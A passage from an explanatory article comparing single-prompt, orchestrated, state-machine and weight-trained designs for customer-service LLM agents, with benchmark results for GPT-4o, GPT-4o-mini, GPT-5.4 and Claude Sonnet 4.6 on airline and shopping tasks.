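The orchestrated agent sometimes repeated questions or skipped whole phases. A model given the entire procedure can better handle a customer who gives details early or changes direction. GPT-4.1 also rated the single prompt higher on task success, accuracy and consistency when it scored the same conversations, but the difference in naturalness nearly disappeared. The single prompt cost 30% to 40% more per conversation because the software had to send the full procedure every time.

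However, the experiment doesn't test rules written in code. The orchestrator used the language model to choose each branch, so many of its failures were routing mistakes by the same model. The judges also scored transcripts for general quality and did not check a database for forbidden changes. The result is good evidence against splitting a conversation into fragments and letting a model route between them, but weak evidence against a fixed check on bookings.

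Balaji and colleagues found the opposite when they used code to choose the branch based on results from the company's software. They give the agent a score of zero if it omits, adds or misorders any software call. Otherwise, its score is the share of values it submitted correctly.

| Situation | GPT-4o, one prompt | GPT-4o, state machine | GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | GPT-4o-mini, state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
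| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| A software call fails | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.326 | 0.816 |
| The customer lacks a detail | 0.309 | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.414 |

The state machine made no difference when everything went smoothly. It helped when something went wrong because it stopped, while agents with a single prompt often carried on. Both models tested are old, and a newer one might well benefit less from a state machine. The researchers' company also uses the state machine design in its products, which is a possible conflict of interest.

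Kang and colleagues' results give some support to that idea. On the airline tasks, the workflow raised the share of tasks passed in all four attempts from 46% to 62% for GPT-5.4, but only from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was better to begin with. On 40 shopping tasks, putting the workflow in GPT-5.4's prompt lowered its pass rate from 57.5% to 35%, while having a second model track its progress raised it to 72.5%. Dennis and colleagues' finding that a model can manage its own procedure evidently doesn't hold for every model and task.

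Developers can also train the procedure into the model. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) describes generating conversations from every valid path through a flowchart and training a model on them, so it doesn't need a long prompt or an orchestrator. This makes each conversation cheaper, but every change to the procedure requires generating new conversations and retraining the model.
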